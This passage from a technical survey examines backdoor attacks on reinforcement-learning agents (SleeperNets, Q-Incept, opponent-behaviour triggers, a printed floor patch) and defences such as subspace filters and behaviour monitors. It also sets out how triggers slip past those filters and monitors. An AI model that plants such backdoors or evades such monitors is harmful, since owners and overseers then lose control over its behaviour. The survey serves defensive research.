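Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that there may be no guarantee for the original environment, which is often nonlinear. In their conclusion, they are less careful and claim that the test "accurately predicts attack success in the original environments". The experiments they describe support the narrower claim, because the attacks target the learned linear versions. An agent that trains directly on HalfCheetah with PPO or SAC has no fixed feature map to put into the program, so the test cannot determine whether that agent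 is safe.

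## Trigger backdoors that leave ordinary performance intact

The attacks in the previous section lower an agent's true return, whereas a backdoor attack has to leave it intact. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that, in an idealised setting, an agent that learns the poisoned task perfectly performs as well as ever on ordinary inputs and always takes the attacker's action on triggered ones. A corruption guarantee can hold in full for such an agent.

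### A poisoned task with the same best policy

The attacker has access to the machine on which the agent trains. After the agent finishes an episode, the attacker reads the whole record, adds the trigger to a small share of the observations, and changes some of the rewards. Earlier attackers had the same access but made these choices step by step, before they could see how the episode would end.

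Earlier attacks also used fixed rewards. On triggered steps, TrojDRL (Kiourti et al., 2019) gives the agent +1 for taking the attacker's target action and −1 for any other action. Rathbun and colleagues prove that fixed rewards can fail however large they are. An agent may give up the bonus once to reach a state where it can collect it many times. In their example, with a discount of 0.9, the wrong action is worth nine times as much as the target action, and increasing the bonus doesn't change that ratio. An agent may also take a slower route through its ordinary task to collect more bonuses, which harms the performance the attacker wants to preserve.

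In SleeperNets, the false reward depends on what the agent can expect to earn next. It cancels the later consequences of a triggered step, so all that matters there is whether the agent takes the target action. A second adjustment cancels the effect of the triggered step on the ordinary step before it. Two theorems follow for the idealised attack:

1. A policy is optimal on the triggered states exactly when it always takes the target action there.
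2. A policy is optimal on the clean states of the poisoned task exactly when it is optimal on the original task.

The second theorem rests on the stronger result that each policy's value on clean states is the same in both tasks. Learning the original task well therefore does nothing to remove the backdoor. As with the attacks of Xu and colleagues, a more capable learner makes the attack more reliable.

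The proofs assume that triggered states never occur in the original task and that each one corresponds to a single clean state. They also assume the attacker knows the value of the agent's current policy, which the practical attack has to estimate from finished episodes. They describe optimal policies, which PPO may not find. The attacker's theorems therefore apply no more directly to real neural networks than the defenders' theorems do. But the attacker can show the trigger to the trained policy and see whether the attack worked, while a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test.

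### Ten false steps in 100,000

The argument in this subsection is an inference from the definitions of regret and contamination, not a published theorem.

Suppose the cart trains for 100,000 steps, or about 33,000 runs. In ten of those runs, an attacker edits the record of the first step so that the picture of the dock includes a yellow sticker. Five of these records show a left turn with a reward of 0, and the other five show a right turn with a reward of 1. No sticker appears in the real warehouse.

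Only 0.01% of all steps are false, but every step recorded at the dock with a sticker is. Averaging these records gives a false value, and so does a trimmed mean, which discards some false records and averages the rest. Uncertainty weighting does not help either. With the settings used for the cart earlier (λ = 1 and α = 0.1), it lowers the estimate for turning right from 0.83 to about 0.46, but the estimate for turning left is still 0. The learner prefers the right turn under every method because there are no true records of the stickered dock.

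The cart still turns left at the ordinary dock, where it has about 33,000 uncorrupted records. Its five right turns lost it 1.5 in reward, while turning right on every run would have lost it about 10,000. With T = 33,333 runs and C = 10, the ideal bound of √T + C limits regret to about 193. This limit is meaningful, and the cart easily satisfies it. But regret on the clean task does not measure what the policy would do at a stickered dock.

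Longer training makes the guarantee look better without removing the backdoor. With a tabular learner, ten false records are enough to plant the backdoor whether the cart trains for 100,000 steps or a billion, so the contaminated fraction of the data can shrink towards zero.

A learner that allows for ten false records could in principle recognise that all ten records with the sticker may be false, and stop or ask for help when it sees the sticker. The optimistic algorithms described earlier instead choose the action with the highest estimate plus bonus. Both turns have five records and so get the same bonus, so the learner chooses the turn with the higher estimate, which is the attacker's. A regret bound gives a designer no reason to add a more cautious rule, since the cart never needs one in the clean task.

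Some guarantees assume a local limit on contamination. Niss and Tewari's, for example, caps the false share of each action's rewards. If a theorem applied such a cap to each state-action pair, the first record at the stickered dock would exceed it, so the theorem would not cover the attack. A theorem with a global budget covers the attacker's edits but does not bound the harm they cause.

Triggered inputs may also lie outside the states that a theorem describes. In one SleeperNets experiment, a simulated car steers around a single vase, and the trigger is a sensor reading that shows four vases close around the car. In another, a Bitcoin trading task, the trigger is an extra yes-or-no input that is always "no" in clean data. The original task defines no reward for such states, and therefore no correct action. People would call the attacker's action wrong because they expect a policy to ignore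 a meaningless mark, but that expectation is not part of the MDP. Defences that try to strip out triggers, which the next section covers, are based on this expectation rather than on regret.

### How a network generalises from a trigger

To backdoor a tabular learner, the attacker must poison every state in which it wants the trigger to work. If the learner generalises across states, the attack can be harder or easier, depending on the features.

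Suppose a linear model predicts how much better left is than right at the dock, using a constant feature and one that equals 1 when the sticker is visible. The honest records put the prediction at 0.3 without the sticker, and the ten false ones put it at −1 with the sticker. The model fits both by giving the sticker feature a weight of −1.3. Without that feature, the model must make the same prediction for both kinds of picture, and the ten false records, pooled with all the honest ones, lower it only from 0.3 to 0.2996.

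Features therefore protect the learner if they cannot represent the trigger, because features that can represent it separate the false records from the honest ones. An engineer who designs features by hand might leave stickers out, but a deep network learns its features from the poisoned data, and a feature for the sticker helps it predict the false rewards. Once the network has that feature, the sticker may also work in pictures of the ramp or the corridor that the attacker never edited.

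Results on Highway Merge, a simulated driving task, fit this account. The agent should merge left to make room for a vehicle joining the highway, and the attacker wants it to merge right. When Rathbun and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the steps, the attack succeeded only 1.1% of the time. At 0.25% it succeeded 95.1% of the time, and at 0.5% it always did. Below some threshold, unpoisoned records of nearly identical images probably outweigh the poisoned ones, and above it the network learns to separate them. At 5%, the attack still worked, but the average clean return fell to 77.4% of normal and varied widely between runs.

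False associations can also spread to clean inputs and expose the attack. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned an agent on Hopper from the start of training. Attack success rose quickly, but ordinary performance stayed near zero throughout, which any clean test would have revealed. Their triggers set an ordinary sensor reading to a chosen value, so a triggered state can look much like a real one. This may be why the backdoor and the ordinary task interfered with each other.

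This protection can fail against an attacker who waits. Li and colleagues delay the poisoning until the agent has stopped improving at its ordinary task, and they optimise the trigger instead of choosing it by hand. With PPO, their attack succeeded 98.3% of the time on Hopper and 99.9% on Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. They report that the poisoned agents' ordinary performance stayed close to that of clean agents.

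### SleeperNets on six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues trained PPO agents on two Atari games, a car-racing game, Highway Merge, the car with the vase, and Bitcoin trading. They averaged the results over three random seeds. To measure attack success, they recorded an ordinary episode, added the trigger to every observation and calculated how likely the agent was to take the target action.

The SleeperNets paper compared its attack with TrojDRL and BadRL, a 2023 attack by Cui and others that concentrates on the states where the target action would do the most damage. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, followed by the clean return as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's, capped at 100%.

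| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL, reduced | BadRL, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Q*bert | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Highway Merge | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Safety Car | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |

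The comparison covers reward-poisoning methods, not the strongest forms of the three attacks. Rathbun and colleagues used a version of TrojDRL that cannot force the agent's actions during training, and a version of BadRL with a fixed trigger instead of an optimised one. They argue that the stronger versions need more access. BadRL did so badly on Highway Merge because it attacks only in states where the target action is especially harmful, and that task has few of them.

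The figures are also each attack's best results across several settings. SleeperNets averaged only about 30% success on Highway Merge when the false rewards were small. Its clean return of 96.5% on Safety Car had a standard deviation of 25 points, so the true loss could be larger or nothing at all. Still, on every task, at least one setting produced a backdoor that worked every time and reduced average clean return little or not at all.

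The attack needed very little false data. The attacker could poison at most 0.005% to 0.5% of the training steps, depending on the task, and stopped whenever the backdoor was already working perfectly. This reduced the poisoning rate to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% on Bitcoin trading. To know when to stop, the attacker must be able to test the agent with the trigger during training.

Such rates are small even for a theorem stated in terms of corrupted episodes rather than steps. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, poisoning 0.001% of the steps corrupts at most 1% of episodes. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted 1% of episodes when they tested their filter on simulated robots.

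### Backdoors without oversized rewards

Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that their false rewards can grow without limit, which would help a defender who scans for outliers. SEVER, the filter used in the robot experiments, might also catch records with such rewards.

In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) examined this weakness and found a way around it. On Q*bert, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced false rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A simple range check would flag these without flagging any true reward. Many training programs also routinely clip or normalise rewards, which may unintentionally weaken these attacks.

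Clipping works because a small reward can't compensate for a large later loss. Suppose an agent can either earn 1 on every later step or end the episode with nothing. At γ = 0.99, the first choice is worth 99. If the attacker wants the agent to end the episode and no false reward can exceed 1, the target action still looks at least 98 points worse.

The new attack also falsifies the record of what the agent did. When an action turns out well, the attack replaces the real observation and action in the log with the trigger and the target action. The agent then learns to expect good results from the target action whenever it sees the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the attack has the same two properties as before, with every reward inside its natural range. A corruption model that allows only false rewards and transitions does not cover this kind of edit.

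They tested the attack, Q-Incept, on PPO agents in seven environments with five random seeds each. All three attacks had to keep their false rewards within the range of the true rewards seen so far. The table gives attack success at the higher of the two poisoning rates they tried.

| Environment | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
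| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (cyber defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

A range limit thus defended well against the older attacks on four of the seven tasks, but the adapted attack got past it completely on five. Testing only against the older attacks could therefore overstate the protection it gives. The false actions were essential to the adapted attack's success. When Rathbun and colleagues left them out on CAGE-2, where the target action is to do nothing while defending a computer network, the success rate stayed below 5%.

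Ordinary performance was mostly similar under all three attacks. Pacman was a partial exception, with an average score of 583 under Q-Incept and about 670 under each of the other two, although scores varied a lot between runs.

Highway Merge resisted the attack best, even with one step in ten poisoned. All its rewards are positive, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. A crash also ends the episode, so a wrong merge loses the agent a lot of reward. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the design of a task could itself limit backdoors. This resembles the intrinsic robustness to reward poisoning in the previous section, although the test for that robustness does not guarantee protection against triggers.

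### When an opponent's behaviour is the trigger

The triggers so far require the attacker to change what the agent observes, both in training and afterwards. In a task with several agents, an attacker can produce the trigger by behaving in a certain way. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in four two-player games between simulated four-legged or humanlike bodies. After the opponent stands still for a short time, the victim begins to play badly.

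The victim needs memory because it must keep playing badly after the opponent starts moving again. Wang and colleagues used an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. They trained one agent to win and another to lose as quickly as possible, then trained the victim to imitate the winner in ordinary games and the loser after the trigger.

The table gives the victim's win rate over 1,000 games. The last column is for an ordinary agent playing against another ordinary agent.

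| Game | Trigger shown | No trigger | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 23.8% | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| Run to Goal, humanlike | 9.9% | 47.1% | 47.4% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 49.9% | 49.5% |
| Sumo | 10.9% | 28.1% | 35.5% |

The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. Without the trigger, the victim did about as well as an ordinary agent in three games. In Sumo, its win rate was about seven points lower than an ordinary agent's, so a careful buyer might have noticed. In the humanlike version of Run to Goal, the backdoor mainly turned wins and losses into ties. The victim lost only 20.8% of the triggered games, compared with 52.2% of the games without the trigger.

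The ordinary agents in the baseline never faced an opponent that stood still, so the evidence doesn't rule out that such strange behaviour would confuse a clean policy too. But the pause should help the victim, so confusion alone seems unlikely to explain such large drops.

A motionless opponent is a legal situation within the game, unlike a sensor reading with three impossible vases. A theorem about the game could therefore include the trigger among its states, but the backdoor would still add very little to regret. If opponents paused in one game in a thousand, a 37-point drop in the win rate for those games would lower the overall win rate by less than 0.04 points.

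No corruption budget applies to this attack, because the attacker is the developer who trains the policy and hands it over. The trigger also had to appear often in training. In the four-legged game, the victim still won 44.2% of triggered games at a poisoning rate of 10%, and 26.0% at a rate of 40%. The malicious practice opponent of Liu, Cullen and colleagues, described earlier, needs much less control over training.

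### A printed patch on the floor

Nearly all tests of these backdoors have taken place in simulation, where the trigger looks exactly as it did in training. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in navigation research. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything, using a policy that combined a camera image with distance readings from a laser scanner.

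The trigger was a small printed patch on the floor. An attacker can place such a patch in view of the camera but cannot control the laser readings, which change with the robot's position. The policy therefore never receives quite the same triggered input twice. To handle this variation, Huang and colleagues used an image generator to produce many different patches during training. They also varied the patches' size, brightness and angle, and poisoned the steps with the most influence on learning. They trained every policy in a simulator and then ran it on the real robot.

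The target behaviour was to turn left, turn right, stop, or drive straight towards an obstacle. All the attacks poisoned 5% of the training steps and varied the patch's appearance in the same ways.

| Attack | PPO: reached the goal, no patch | PPO: attack succeeded | TRPO: reached the goal, no patch | TRPO: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
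| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

The new attack lowered the PPO robot's ordinary performance by only two percentage points. An owner who tested the robot without the patch would be unlikely to notice the drop. The results include neither the number of trials nor margins of error, so small differences between the attacks mean little.

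The order of the older attacks changed completely. SleeperNets had been the most successful in its own simulations and was the least successful on the robot. Huang and colleagues attribute this to triggers that fail when the other sensor readings vary. The success rate of their own attack fell from 83.5% to 43.4% when they replaced the generated patches with a single fixed one, to 56.7% when they stopped varying the appearance of the patches, and to 51.6% when they poisoned steps at random instead of choosing the influential ones. Even the version with a fixed patch succeeded twice as often as SleeperNets.

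Different access to training may also explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only add triggers to a small share of the training data and cannot change the reward function. But their algorithm also updates the policy directly towards the target behaviour on the triggered images, which requires control of the training program. The SleeperNets attacker does not need that control. A corruption budget does not cover Huang and colleagues' attack either, because the attack changes the learning rule as well as the data.

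Raising the poisoning rate to 10% increased attack success to 88.7% and lowered the rate at which the robot reached its goal without a patch to 87.3%. At 15%, attack success was 89.4%, but the robot's success rate without a patch was only 81.6%, nearly ten points below the clean policy's.

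## A provable filter for triggers and the trigger that passed it

A user who downloads a backdoored policy and lacks the resources to retrain it can still control the observations it receives. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a filter that strips unfamiliar patterns from each observation before it reaches the policy. Their theorem limits how much return the agent loses while the trigger is showing, so it covers the harm a backdoor causes, which a regret bound does not. The filter worked on two Atari games. But the theorem assumes that a trigger lies outside the patterns of ordinary play, and a later attack passed the filter by using a single missing tile as its trigger.

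### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

The defender needs a period in which no trigger can appear, such as a few days of test-driving a car in a closed facility. If each observation s is a vector of D numbers, the method has five steps:

1. Run the policy for n trigger-free episodes and take one observation from each.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, the average of ssᵀ over these observations. It records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.
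3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to each other, and rank them by eigenvalue, the amount of variation along each.
4. Keep the d leading directions, which span the "safe subspace".
5. In deployment, replace every observation with the nearest point in the safe subspace, and give that point to the policy.

Suppose a cart has two wheel counters that always agree, so its clean observations are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on. These observations vary in only one direction, and the filter replaces both readings with their average. If an attacker changes (2, 2) to (3, 1), the filter restores (2, 2). If the attacker changes it to (3, 3), the filter leaves it unchanged. If the attacker changes only one counter, giving (4, 2), the filter returns (3, 3), so part of the change gets through.

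### What the theorem guarantees

The attacker's policy is optimal in ordinary play and may do anything elsewhere, as long as its action probabilities change at a rate of at most L as the observation changes. The attacker may add a trigger at any step and choose it based on everything that has happened so far. The trigger changes the agent's observation but not the true state. The crucial assumption is that every trigger lies at right angles to the safe subspace, like the change from (2, 2) to (3, 1).

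With enough clean episodes, the theorem then guarantees, with high probability, that

V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε,

where V* is the value of the best policy without triggers, V is the value of the filtered policy with triggers, and the λs are the eigenvalues of the discarded directions. The first term is the cost of losing ordinary information, and it is zero if clean observations never vary in those directions. The second, ε, is the error from estimating the subspace from a limited sample.

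The trigger does not appear in the bound. Projecting a sum gives the same result as projecting each part and adding, and a trigger at right angles to the subspace projects to zero. The filtered policy therefore acts as if the trigger were absent.

The number of clean episodes must be at least of order

dD/((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

multiplied by several other factors. One of these is large if the kept and discarded directions have similar amounts of variation, because a finite sample may then confuse them.

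### Two Atari games and a vacuous bound

Bharti and colleagues trained their own backdoored policies to test the filter. In Boxing, the policy reads 32 numbers from the game's memory, one of which is always zero in ordinary play. Setting that number to 255 makes the agent walk up to its opponent and stop fighting back. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of tiles, the policy reads four images of 84 × 84 pixels. Adding a 6 × 6 square to the upper left of these images makes the agent stop moving and lose its lives.

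Bharti and colleagues found that, given enough clean samples, the filtered policy scored as well with the trigger as the backdoored policy did without it in both Boxing and Breakout. Boxing required at most 24 clean samples and Breakout tens of thousands.

The theorem requires far more samples than the experiments used. For Breakout, D is 28,224 and d was about 20,000. With γ = 0.99 and every other factor set to 1, limiting ε to 10, a tenth of the largest possible loss, takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes. The 32,768 samples of one Breakout test give an ε of about 1.3 million, which makes the bound vacuous because the loss can never exceed 100. The bound is also vacuous for Boxing, where 24 samples give an ε of about 57,000.

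A simpler argument explains why so few samples were enough. Every direction in which the sample varies is a combination of clean observations. If one number in the observation is zero in every clean sample, it is also zero in every combination, so the filter removes a trigger that uses only that number, however small the sample is. Extra samples help only by preserving more of the information the policy needs. The idea behind the theorem worked in practice at a scale where its error bound gives no useful guarantee.

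The defender also has to choose d, the number of directions to keep. Bharti and colleagues found that keeping too few discards useful information and keeping too many lets the trigger through. They set d where the eigenvalues dropped sharply, at 24 in Boxing and about 20,000 in Breakout.

### A tile that never goes missing

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) designed a trigger to get past the filter. They trained a Breakout agent in the same way as before, but the trigger was a single missing tile in the wall. Gaps are common in Breakout, but the game's mechanics make this one practically impossible. They call such triggers "in-distribution" because each looks like an ordinary observation, though it almost never occurs unless someone arranges it.

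The filter removed the original white square, which Vyas and colleagues describe as 3 × 3 pixels, and the agent recovered. It did not remove the missing-tile trigger, and the agent's score did not recover at any sample size. The defence also failed at every number of directions they tried, up to 28,000, although the score rose slightly with more than 25,000.

The filter fails because a subspace contains every sum and difference of the observations that define it, including pictures that never occur. Suppose the ball can reach an upper tile only after breaking the lower tile beneath it. Clean play then produces three pictures of this part of the wall:

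- W, with both tiles present
- W − a, with the lower tile missing
- W − a − b, with both tiles missing

The impossible picture, with only the upper tile missing, is W − b. But

W − b = W − (W − a) + (W − a − b),

so it is a combination of the three clean pictures and lies exactly in their subspace. Projection leaves it unchanged. The covariance matrix records that both tiles can disappear, but a linear filter can't represent the rule that one must disappear first.

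Lowering d far enough would remove the gap, but the filter would also erase real gaps, which the agent needs to see. The problem may be worse for a robot with a camera, because almost every pixel varies as the robot moves and few directions remain unused.

The filter was also slow. Vyas and colleagues report that it ran for several days, longer than training the agent. The computation needed to find the eigenvectors grows with D³, and each projection takes up to D² operations, or about 800 million per step for Breakout. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured only about 2.2 hours, including 1,000 test episodes, but that was still nearly ten times as long as running the policy without a filter.

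### How much of a trigger gets through

The filter can also remove only part of a trigger. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) measured several such cases in *ORAN-DEFEND*, using data from a mobile network. Their policy reads 160 numbers (eight signal measurements at each of 20 time steps), and their filter keeps 20 directions. They adapted four attacks to this task, including SleeperNets and Q-Incept from the previous section.

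The filter restored all the lost return under every attack when the triggers were built to lie outside the safe subspace, as the algebra predicts. The next set of triggers made the measured signal look worse by changing the same numbers that the policy relies on. The third column below follows from the second by Pythagoras' theorem.

| Attack | Length of trigger outside the subspace | Length left inside | Lost return restored |
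|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% |

The SleeperNets row shows that a trigger can work even when a large part of it lies outside the subspace. The two percentages add up to more than 100% because the parts are at right angles, as in the cart example when only one counter changes.

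Uddin and colleagues found that the distance between an observation and its projection was little better than guessing at detecting triggers partly inside the subspace. Under TrojDRL, triggered observations even tended to lie closer to the subspace than clean ones.

An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, did much better. Uddin and colleagues trained one on clean data alone, and it restored at least 94% of the lost return under all four attacks. An autoencoder can learn curved relationships that a flat subspace misses. However, the projection theorem does not cover autoencoders, and the experiments did not include a trigger designed to survive reconstruction.

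They also showed that the filter depends on clean data. When a tenth of the observations used to estimate the safe subspace contained the trigger, the filter's recovery under BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the estimated subspace then included the trigger's directions.

### Watching the network's activations

A trigger that looks ordinary in the image may still have an unusual effect inside the network, since it has to change the policy's behavior. Vyas and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent must cross a river of lava through a gap and reach a goal. The trigger was a cross formed by the river and three extra squares of lava. The backdoored agent walked into the lava when it saw the cross, but otherwise succeeded about 95% of the time, the same as a clean agent.

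Their detector records the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and sets a normal range for each neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. During a new episode, it counts activations outside these ranges and raises an alarm if there are too many. The best version detected 92% of triggered episodes and raised false alarms on 3% of clean ones.

These figures are probably optimistic for a real defender. Vyas and colleagues tried nine combinations of percentiles with 80 alarm thresholds each, and chose the best by testing them on triggered episodes. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose this way. The experiment also used only one backdoored agent and did not test the detector on the missing tile in Breakout.

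Even a 3% false alarm rate is a burden if triggers are rare. If one run in 1,000 contains a trigger, the detector would raise about 30 false alarms for every run that contains one. The right response to an alarm also depends on the task. A car could hand control to a human driver, but many systems have nobody to take over.

The detector has no provable guarantee, and Vyas and colleagues did not test it against an adaptive attack. An attacker who controls training could reward the network for keeping its activations within the normal range while it responds to the trigger. Nothing in the method rules this out, but how well it would work is unknown.

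### Retraining the policy or correcting its actions

SHINE, a defence from 2024, reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy to ignore it. BehaviorGuard, the defence of Yu and colleagues, leaves the policy unchanged and monitors its action probabilities. At each step, it measures how far they are from their averages in clean runs, relative to their usual spread. After five unusual steps in a row, it begins to replace each of the policy's actions, with probability one half, by the action most common at that point in clean runs.

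Yu and colleagues compared these defences with subspace projection. The times include preparation and 1,000 test episodes.

| Defence | Breakout score, no trigger | Breakout score, trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 14 minutes |
| Subspace projection | 212 | 221 | 2.2 hours |
| SHINE | 506 | 571 | 6.8 hours |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 35 minutes |

Projection protected the agent from the trigger here but halved its ordinary performance, which contradicts the results of Bharti and colleagues. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reported only a small loss. In its version of the task, the filtered agent scored 21.5 with or without the trigger, compared with 22.9 for the unfiltered agent on clean input. A different choice of d could explain the disagreement.

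SHINE's results are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce the published performance, even though they used the official code and corresponded with SHINE's first author. Yu and colleagues obtained strong results with SHINE against ordinary attacks, but it recovered only 72% of the lost performance on average against an attack that keeps false rewards within a normal range. BehaviorGuard recovered all of the performance lost to that attack.

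BehaviorGuard has no guarantee, and Yu and colleagues leave to future work attackers who try to minimise the drift in action probabilities. Correction starts only after five unusual steps in a row, so an even simpler attack, a trigger that acts for four steps at a time, would never set it off. A few bad moves may not matter much in a game, but a single bad move can drive a cart off a ramp.

Another weakness is that BehaviorGuard chooses replacement actions by time step, without checking that the agent is in a similar state. This may work in Atari games because episodes often unfold in similar ways. But a cart that left the dock a few seconds late could receive an action meant for a different place. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need recalibrating when conditions change.

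### Searching for the trigger in a simulator

*Plan2Cleanse* treats the search for a trigger as a planning problem. It was designed mainly for backdoors that an opponent activates through its own moves, like the motionless opponent in the previous section. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs, to try sequences of opponent moves in a simulator, and further explores the ones that make the policy perform badly. In deployment, if the opponent's move resembles a known trigger, *Plan2Cleanse* simulates several possible responses and picks the best.

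Chen and colleagues compared tree search with *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which trains a second agent to find harmful moves and then retrains the policy. In a race between two humanlike bodies, tree search found a working trigger in 99.7% of trials and PolicyCleanse in 60.9%. In a simulated mobile network whose backdoor rarely responded to its trigger, the rates were 73.5% and 12.1%. Tree search reported no triggers in policies without a backdoor.

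Finding a trigger did not always lead to a better defence. In the humanlike race, the victim's win rate under attack rose from 34.7% to 53.3%, above a clean policy's 47.0%. In the four-legged version, it reached only 31.3%, while *PolicyCleanse* reached 40.3%. Each replanned action in these races also takes about 2,000 simulated steps.

Chen and colleagues say that the search cannot guarantee finding a rare trigger. Their main experiments do not include a backdoor designed to evade the search, whereas *PolicyCleanse* reports good results against adaptive attacks. The search also covers only certain kinds of trigger. In Atari games, it tests small patches in different places, so it might miss a trigger that depends on an unusual arrangement of ordinary objects.

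### A theorem about ordinary steps

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) is a defence with some theory behind it. It uses records of the policy's behaviour in a clean environment to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. During deployment, the defence computes the model's uncertainty about each new state-action pair. High uncertainty means the pair is unlike the clean records, so the defence treats it as a possible sign of a backdoor.

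The detector works during the episode and does not need access to the policy's internals. Across seven games, it rated a random triggered step as more suspicious than a random clean one about 86% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This held both for triggers in the observation and for triggers in an opponent's behaviour. A defence that must decide at every step whether to intervene would still make many errors.

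The accompanying theorem puts an upper limit on the uncertainty at a step, and this limit falls as the number of similar clean records grows. With unlimited clean data, the uncertainty at ordinary steps goes to zero. This supports a low rate of false alarms, but detecting a backdoor requires the uncertainty at triggered steps to stay high, and an upper limit can't ensure that. If a triggered step closely resembles clean ones, the theorem implies its uncertainty will be low too.

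Guo and Huang also tested adaptive attacks, in experiments separate from those behind these averages. Any protection against such attacks has to come from how the model represents behaviour, not from the theorem.

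## Uncertainty weighting and its successors on corrupted offline datasets

Researchers have tested ideas from corruption theory on neural networks most often in offline learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed log. One idea, uncertainty weighting, roughly doubled average scores on falsified logs, although the neural version omits several steps of the proof. Later methods score higher and rely less on theory. However, nearly all the tests used attacks that were not tailored to the defence.

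### Weighting a whole log at once

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends uncertainty weighting, which gives unfamiliar records less weight, from online learning to logged data.

An offline learner can't try uncertain actions to learn more about them, so this algorithm subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead of adding a bonus. For example, if the log contains 1,000 right turns and one lucky left turn, the cart will keep turning right.

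The weights are also harder to compute offline. An online algorithm can weight each record using only the records before it, but in a logged dataset each record's uncertainty depends on the weights of all the others, which in turn depend on those records' uncertainties. The offline algorithm starts with every weight at 1 and repeatedly recomputes them all until no weight falls by more than half in one pass.

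Suppose the log contains 25 records of the cart turning left, and records lose weight when their uncertainty exceeds 0.1, as in the earlier example. If we ignore the small constant λ, the first pass gives each record an uncertainty of 0.2 and a weight of 0.5. Further passes would lower the weight to 0.35, then 0.30, approaching 0.25. The algorithm can stop at 0.5 because the proof still holds when weights are off by a factor of two.

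### A guarantee for well-explored logs

The theorem bounds the gap in value between the best policy and the learned one. If the rewards in an episode sum to at most 1, and constants and logarithms are left out, the bound is

gap ≤ H√(ln N/(cn)) + ζ/(cn),

where n is the number of episodes in the log, ln N is again the size of the model family, and c measures how well the log explores the task. For any two value functions in the family, the average squared difference over the log must be at least c times the square of their largest difference anywhere. If no cart in the log ever took the ramp, two functions can agree on every record and still disagree about the ramp, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. Ye and colleagues also give a version that needs the log to cover only what the best policy does, but the size of that bound depends on the computed weights.

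In a linear MDP, c is at best about 1/d, which gives

Hd^1.5/√n + dζ/n.

Ye and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of the corruption term, even if it knows ζ. An earlier bound, from Zhang and others in 2022, had a corruption term of d√(ζ/n). With ten features and ζ/n = 0.0001, the old term is 0.1 and the new one is 0.001. The settings differ slightly because the newer theorem covers an adversary who interferes while the log is being collected, so one false transition changes the rest of the episode.

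The bound is vacuous for networks of the size used in the experiments. Their last hidden layer has 256 units, and the log for HalfCheetah contains about 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Treating the 256 units as the features of a linear MDP makes the first term about 130,000, while the largest possible gap is 1. In the heaviest reward attack, Ye and colleagues estimate the total corruption at 5.99 million, or about 6,000 per episode. The best return in that test was about 7,400, so after rescaling, ζ/n is about 0.8 and the corruption term is about 200. The general version of the bound is no better, because two networks can have the same outputs on every logged record and different outputs elsewhere, which makes c zero or nearly zero.

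Theoretical work from December 2025 deals with sparse linear problems, in which only a few of the d features matter. Guarantees that depend mainly on the number of relevant features would help when d is large, but someone still has to supply the features.

### Ten networks in place of the theoretical uncertainty

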